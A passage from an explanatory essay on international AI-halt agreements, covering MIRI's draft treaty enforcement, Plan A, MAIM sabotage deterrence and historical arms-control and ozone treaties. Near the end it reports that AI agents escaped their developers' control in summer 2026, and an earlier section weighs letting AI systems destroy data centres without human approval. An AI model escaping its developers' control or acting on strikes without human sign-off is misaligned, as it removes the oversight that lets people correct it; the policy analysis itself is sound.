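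| Step | Who can take it | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Any party | Nothing |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council | Veto by a Council member |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, call for sanctions | Executive Council | Veto by a Council member |
| Trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans | Any party | Nothing |
| Appeal to the UN Security Council | Any party | Veto by a permanent member |
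| Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes | Any party with credible evidence | Nothing beforehand; the Executive Council reviews it |

The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when they agree. The draft doesn't suspend the vote of a member under suspicion, so either could refuse an inspection on its own soil and block a finding against itself. The ladder works well against a smaller country, but its collective middle steps can fail against the two states most able to build superintelligence, leaving their rivals with sanctions or force. Negotiators could suspend the accused member's vote, but Washington and Beijing might then refuse to sign.

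The last step in the draft is "Protective Actions", which must be necessary and proportionate. A party that attacks may not annex territory or overthrow a government. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues admit that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated, but they spell theirs out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen.

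The claimed right to strike rests on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one, so the legal argument is open to dispute. It is weakest against a country that never signed the agreement.

### What Plan A offers instead

Under Plan A, countries handle most disputes through ordinary diplomacy. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a Chinese company that develops a method that lets AI keep learning on the job but breaks existing safety techniques. Because companies publish their research activity as it happens, foreign scientists notice at once. If the Chinese regulator won't intervene, the United States can complain, impose tariffs or threaten to leave China out of the next Olympics.

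The last resort is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would place new data centres abroad and build chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from its rival. Using both methods provides a backup if someone hacks the codes. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be so expensive that no government would use it over a trade dispute. One critic objects that the AI Futures Project's plan describes this stalemate in detail but provides no procedure for making decisions.

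Because of the high cost, Davidson also doubts that a government would carry out the threat. In a nuclear standoff, he writes in his essay for Forethought, fear of retaliation stops a government from attacking, but under Plan A the same fear could stop it from punishing a cheat. A delay of a few days might be enough for a cheat to finish an intelligence explosion, or to land troops to defend its data centres. A third power adds a further difficulty, because if China could reach some of Europe's data centres and the United States could not, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

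Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually destroy the data centres of a country that broke the deal, without waiting for human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but nobody would be there to catch a false alarm, as people did in 1980 when American computers wrongly showed a Soviet missile attack. It would also be hard to reconcile with the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in major military operations.

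Kokotajlo accepts that other countries might not carry out the threat. In his example, a new American president decides that superintelligence is now safe, and foreign governments aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies to stop him. Kokotajlo argues that the world would still have had several years of slower progress in which to study the risks. That is a good argument for Plan A over an open race. But if governments won't act unless they are frightened enough, the threat only stops projects they recognise as extremely dangerous, and his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

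### Deterrence without a treaty

States might restrain one another without signing an agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, set out this idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's work on AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and it is the basis of MIRI's Threat of Sabotage scenario. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Because each state expects this, none tries. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

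MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, relying on intelligence that may be wrong. MAIM also requires data centres to be vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence is more stable when weapons can survive one.

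*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM is better than a race because threats of sabotage slow both sides down. But it warns that AI projects may become resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. If they do, governments could threaten only missile strikes, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

According to Barnett and Scher, deterrence requires red lines that states can monitor and have clearly communicated, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. Red lines are difficult because companies hand research over to AI gradually. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about AI research that runs without people, which they call intelligence recursion. Whether research runs without people is a better test than the size of a training run, but a foreign intelligence service would still have to judge how much of a company's research its AI was doing.

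Proving the ability to sabotage is difficult too, because a government may not be believed unless it reveals how it would break into a rival's data centre, and revealing that gives the rival a chance to fix the weakness. Barnett and Scher also question whether sabotage would work repeatedly, and whether slow-moving governments would develop the methods in time.

A state could bury its data centres or spread them out to protect them from sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that burying them would be expensive and take years, during which rivals could act. Dispersal is cheaper. If a state divides a project among 20 sites and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all 20 is only 12 per cent (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). But on average only two sites would survive, and with a tenth of the chips the project would take roughly ten times as long. Sabotage can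 therefore work without disabling every site, provided the attacker uses the extra time.

Escalation is a more serious objection. A cyberattack that ruins a training run might not provoke a military response, but a missile that kills people in Virginia or Guizhou probably would. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree on which responses count as more severe and build data centres far from cities. These steps would lower the death toll, but a government that had lost its most valuable industrial project might still retaliate.

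False alarms could be common even if intelligence services were good. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 2 per cent of years, and analysts detect 90 per cent of those bids but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. About 27 per cent of their alarms would be genuine (0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049)). A president who bombed a data centre after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no such bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce such mistakes through inspections, but these require some of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to do without.

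### From deterrence to a treaty

Deterrence can begin without negotiations, and a government can't escape it by refusing to sign a treaty. But a treaty lets states agree in advance on what to forbid, and it lets a suspect clear its name before anyone attacks. MIRI's draft gives an innocent government five days to explain itself, while under MAIM that government might first learn of the suspicion when its computers fail.

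The threat of sabotage could make a treaty more attractive. In the invented prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. If a rival has at least a one in three chance of wrecking the project and reducing the racer's payoff to 1, racing alone is on average no better than mutual restraint. A state that fears being attacked by mistake also has a reason to let inspectors in.

A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground. This might look safer than opening them to a rival, but it would make inspections harder to negotiate later. Sabotage that came to light could end talks altogether. Deterrence seems more likely to lead to a treaty if negotiations start while both sides' data centres are still exposed, since each side then has a weakness to bargain over. Once one side has hardened its data centres, it has less to gain from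 an agreement.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes compute destruction under the plan as a version of MAIM, except that each state agrees to keep its new data centres within the other's reach so that both remain vulnerable. A separate extension of MAIM would move most frontier compute into a few monitored facilities run by an international organisation. The organisation could deny a dangerous project access to chips, and individual states could still intervene if the organisation failed. Both designs address the problem of hardened targets, but neither can work until the major powers agree to it.

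### States that never join

MIRI's draft offers reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stay out may not own or run, without supervision, chips that could lead to superintelligence, and members may not supply them with such chips. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly every country.

Some of the countries a deal would need have a lot of bargaining power. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Beijing would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position on nuclear weapons, where it accepts inspections and considers itself bound by a treaty it hasn't joined. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would each bargain over security guarantees, exemptions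 and their industries' profits. Such bargaining wouldn't necessarily prevent a deal, but it makes MIRI's expectation look optimistic.

A chip embargo can hold back a country that has no advanced factories of its own, but the effect fades. A hold-out with 100,000 H100s when supplies stop could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in nine or ten months. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, as MIRI estimates, then two years later it could train an equally capable model in about a month. An embargo therefore works best alongside a limit on published research.

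If China were the hold-out, the embargo would be weaker still. Beijing is building its own chip industry, and every new restriction, including the chip controls of November 2026, gives it another reason to. China still needs Dutch lithography machines to make the most advanced chips, but the embargo will lose that leverage if Chinese engineers learn to build comparable machines. Washington therefore has an incentive to trade chip access for inspections before China can manage without American chips. According to the Center for AI Safety, *Superintelligence Strategy* instead combines deterrence, tight control over who gets chips, and investment in American factories.

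Export controls can also make an agreement harder to verify, because they encourage smuggling. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that smuggling could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one, because Beijing has to know where China's chips are before it can show them to inspectors. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

### Leaving lawfully

MIRI's draft agreement lets any party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with the convention's 90 days. During those 12 months, the departing state has to put its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or disable them permanently. After it leaves, the other parties may still attack it if it works towards superintelligence.

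This is easier to impose on a small country than on a superpower. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would still have a Council veto over where its chips went. If it then expelled the inspectors, a single data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations within the year, 120 times the draft's limit for a training run. The notice period gives other states time to respond only if inspectors keep control of the chips throughout.

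The race would then restart with more compute than before. Davidson raised this "dry tinder" problem about Plan A, but a halt could have it too. MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient AI chips, yet it lets factories keep making monitored chips. Scher and colleagues concede that if the chips and the industry behind them were dismantled, a country might have to spend a decade or more rebuilding before it could break out. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI.

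*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, explains how a breakdown of the deal could return both countries to roughly where they started. Each would fall back on its stored chips and lose almost everything built since the deal. The new data centres would be close to the rival's territory, so that the owner couldn't defend them. The owner would destroy the chips as it withdrew, to prevent the rival from taking them. If the data centres were farther away, the two sides might fight over them or decide that destroying them wasn't worth the trouble.

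This would restore the old balance in chips but not in knowledge, because companies cannot take back the training methods they published during the deal. The post cites another co-author's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously declining within ten years. The post's writer puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the deal, or threatening to, at about 20 per cent. On these numbers, negotiators should give at least as much attention to how an agreement ends as to how parties might cheat.

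Scher and colleagues mention other ways to make withdrawal harder, such as chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Each of these measures also lets foreign governments shut down a member's economy while the agreement is in force.

### Power over the enforcers

Enforcement strong enough to stop a superpower could also coerce other countries. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China appoint the head of the technical body, control its budget and can amend the agreement without the other members' consent. They could tighten the limits on a competitor's industry and justify this as a safety measure. Scher and colleagues propose to limit this danger through narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency. But another country that suspected abuse would have to complain to a Council made up of the United States and China. Giving other states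 a seat on the Council would be a stronger safeguard, although each additional veto would slow enforcement.

Plan A has no global regulator, so no single body could use the treaty to run the world's AI. The greater danger is the power of national governments, since a president who can stop any AI company can also favour a loyal one. Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee should oversee the president's decisions. A court might restrain a president, but the Chinese leadership faces no comparable check at home, so the main protection there would be research records that foreigners can read.

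The same problem is worse for the proposed organisation that would hold most of the world's frontier compute. Under the proposal, states could intervene if it became tyrannical, so they would need to keep enough force to defeat it. That would check the organisation's power, but a state strong enough to stop it from abusing that power could also stop it from enforcing the rules.

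## Have rival states made and kept comparable agreements before?

No past agreement has required rival powers to stop improving a technology as useful across their economies as AI. Older agreements can still show how parts of an AI deal might work, such as inspections, payments or bans without verification.

| Agreement | Dates | Main terms | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Proposed 1946 | International control of atomic energy, then no American bombs | International inspectors | No agreement |
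| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Five states keep nuclear weapons; the others renounce them and get civilian technology | Inspections of nuclear material | Nine nuclear powers today |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | No biological weapons | None | Large Soviet breach |
| INF Treaty | Signed 1987, in force 1988 | No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections on site until 2001 | Success at first, collapse in 2019 |
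| Montreal Protocol | Signed 1987, in force 1989 | Cuts in chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and measurements of the air | Production almost over |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Its delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Baruch also wanted penalties for violations and argued that no country should be able to use its UN veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

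The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and wanted the bombs abolished before any authority was set up. The Americans refused because they were rapidly demobilising their conventional forces and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, according to *international control*, a US Department of Energy history published by OSTI. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a LessWrong forum post.

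The plan might have failed even with a better order of steps. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already ten months old when Baruch presented the plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one.

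The timing of an AI halt would be easier to arrange, because the United States and China could stop training on the same day and neither has a superintelligence to give up. But the United States would keep its better models, so China could make a milder version of the Soviet complaint. MIRI's draft avoids the quarrel over the veto by giving one to both countries, which makes the agreement easier to sign but harder to enforce.

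It is still remarkable that the American government made such an offer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of international crisis can turn proposals that would normally look naive into official policy.

### A ban that nobody checked

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention followed three years later. It lets states work with dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, so a state making weapons can claim that its laboratories serve those purposes. States can report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

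The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. Western governments were suspicious, especially after the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, but they had no account from inside the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

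This record suggests that whistleblowers are less likely to expose a covert AI project than one might hope. If Biopreparat employed an average of 15,000 people over 15 years, it produced one such defector per 225,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 staff would have less than a one in a thousand chance of exposure in a given year, compared with 87 per cent in the earlier example, which assumed that each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project. The Soviet rate is probably too pessimistic for AI, since Soviet scientists could rarely travel, many didn't know what their work was for, and nobody had set up a reward scheme. But a government hiding an AI project would copy as many of those conditions as it could.

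Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies could make the same argument against inspections of their code.

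### Access in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have it. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty isn't the only reason the number is low. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes.

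At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked mainly what governments declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret nuclear weapons programme partly at a site they regularly visited, and the inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but governments can choose whether to accept it. An AI agreement that relied on lists of declared data centres would be open to the same kind of evasion.

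MIRI's draft similarly offers smaller countries access to AI infrastructure if they forgo dangerous development. The nuclear record suggests that many would accept, particularly if they also got security guarantees. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest states keep their weapons and set no deadline for disarmament, while an AI halt would have to restrain the strongest developers from the start. The treaty therefore provides little evidence about whether the United States and China would agree to a halt.

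### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty is better evidence of what bitter rivals will accept. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, most of them based in Europe or aimed at it. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could visit declared sites at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so the Americans could use X-ray equipment to check what left the factory. Telling permitted AI work from forbidden training on the same chips is a similar problem, although a missile stage, unlike a training run, has a fixed size and shape.

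Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race, and both countries kept the long-range missiles their nuclear deterrents depended on. A complete ban also simplified inspection, because finding a single banned missile would prove a breach. An AI agreement that allowed some training would lack this advantage.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its terms provided. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile by the late 2000s, and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied this and did not change course despite five years of complaints. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Trump had also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. American intelligence had detected the suspected breach, but Washington had no way to make Russia comply.

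### Payments and penalties

The Montreal Protocol built on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which was a disappointment, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, because it provided for research, monitoring and cooperation but set no limits on chemicals. Scientists then discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed at Montreal to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and freeze their use of three other chemicals. They repeatedly tightened these limits. By 2018 the protocol had stopped 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

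Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so countries that stay out lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without funding. In 1990 the members created a fund of $160 million for its first three years and promised to raise it to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

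Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been good but imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. Scientists could detect the violations because CFC-11 escapes into air that anyone can sample, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

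Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when they make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply. The protocol's trade rules and payments did this, but the underlying costs were also low. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and American officials had calculated that preventing skin cancer would be worth many times the cost of the cuts. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that climate negotiators copied the protocol's system of different targets and timetables for different countries, with disappointing results. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace. AI negotiators could copy the payments and the trade ban, but a deal would be far easier if companies had a safe product to sell instead. This is one reason to fund work such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

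### What the statistics add

Famous treaties may not be typical. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records for every study that had measured what a treaty achieved. They found 224 and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Because the studies measured very different outcomes, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, which expresses how far a result is from zero relative to its uncertainty.

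Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them.

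Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature associated with better results was enforcement, which includes financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. An AI agreement that goes no further than an incident hotline or a promise to share test results may therefore achieve little. However, enforcement may not fully explain the better results, since governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply.

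The effects were also largest at signing. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, studies found much smaller effects from ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. Hoffman, who wrote that account, thinks this shows that treaties work by changing norms. It could also mean that governments sign when they have already begun to change their behaviour.

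These results apply only loosely to a deal between the United States and China. The review covered treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the INF Treaty and every other purely American–Soviet agreement. Its averages also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, since environmental treaties as a group showed no measurable effect. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better, which favours starting with two countries. The reason may be that large groups weaken the terms until everybody can agree.

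### Binding the next president

A president who can't get two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty can ask both houses of Congress to approve a deal by ordinary majorities, instead of relying on an executive agreement. In 1972, Nixon asked both houses to approve the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missile launchers in this way.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 shows what can follow when a president acts on his own authority. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade and far above the 3.67 per cent the deal allowed. Israel and the United States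 bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A government asked to put its AI chips under inspection could reasonably fear that it would comply and still lose what it had been promised.

Senate approval would not remove that fear. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and Trump withdrew from it without asking senators again. George W. Bush had done the same with a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Climate agreements have been even less stable. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

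Congress can make an agreement's limits harder for a president to undo by writing them into ordinary law. In 1990 it wrote the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals into the Clean Air Act, so a president who left the Montreal Protocol could not have freed American companies from the phase-out by himself. Congress could do the same with limits on AI training. A president who opposed the limits could still enforce them weakly, but he would need Congress to repeal the law.

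China's leaders don't have to hand power to an elected opponent, so their promises may outlast an American president's. But no independent court or legislature could stop them from changing their minds.

### After New START

An agreement can also fail because nobody replaces it. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2023 Russia refused to resume them and stopped sharing data. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that both governments said they were still observing the limits.

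In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all.

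Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. China replies that its arsenal is much smaller and that asking it to join disarmament talks at this stage is "neither fair nor reasonable". It could raise the same objection to a limit on AI that preserved an American lead.

On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). RT reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that he saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three.

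New START's former chief negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, told ABC News that American intelligence could judge whether Russia was keeping its promises. That made it easier to keep following the treaty's limits without inspectors. Neither the United States nor China could be as confident about the other's AI research.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

One expert told CNA in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One possible reason is that companies own the leading AI models and can lobby, sue or move staff abroad, whereas governments ordered and owned the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev scrapped. Earlier treaties have faced this obstacle too. The Montreal Protocol restrained private chemical companies, and inspectors visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

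The civilian value of AI chips is a bigger problem. Destroying a missile costs the economy almost nothing, and refrigerators work without CFCs. Nuclear power is valuable, but most reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, far below weapons grade, so inspectors can look for a physical difference between fuel and bomb material. AI chips offer no such difference, because the same chip can do work for a hospital and later train a banned model.

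Software can also be copied, so a breach may be impossible to reverse. Someone who has downloaded a model can make more copies in hours, whereas a dismantled missile stays dismantled, and a country that wants highly enriched uranium has to produce it or steal a heavy, guarded material. The AI chip is the closest equivalent to uranium, but MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for training falls by two-thirds a year, and no discovery has ever cut the uranium needed for a bomb that quickly.

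Arms control negotiators also had time that AI negotiators may not get. Talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in 1981 and produced the INF Treaty in 1987, and the two sides destroyed the last of the missiles in 1991. The weapons changed little in those ten years. An AI treaty that took as long from 2026 would reach its final stage in 2036. AI would probably change much more in that time, so the treaty's members would have to keep revising its limits, as the Montreal Protocol's members did.

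Finally, no demonstration of the danger has convinced every government. By 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments have to act. The breaches of summer 2026 showed that AI agents can escape their developers' control, but people who doubt that superintelligence is possible can regard those breaches as ordinary security failures.

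Governments don't always wait for proof, however. When they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But the hole alarmed the public, the theory was plausible, and the first cuts were affordable. AI negotiators may also have public alarm and a plausible theory, but a halt would cost far more than the first cuts in CFCs.
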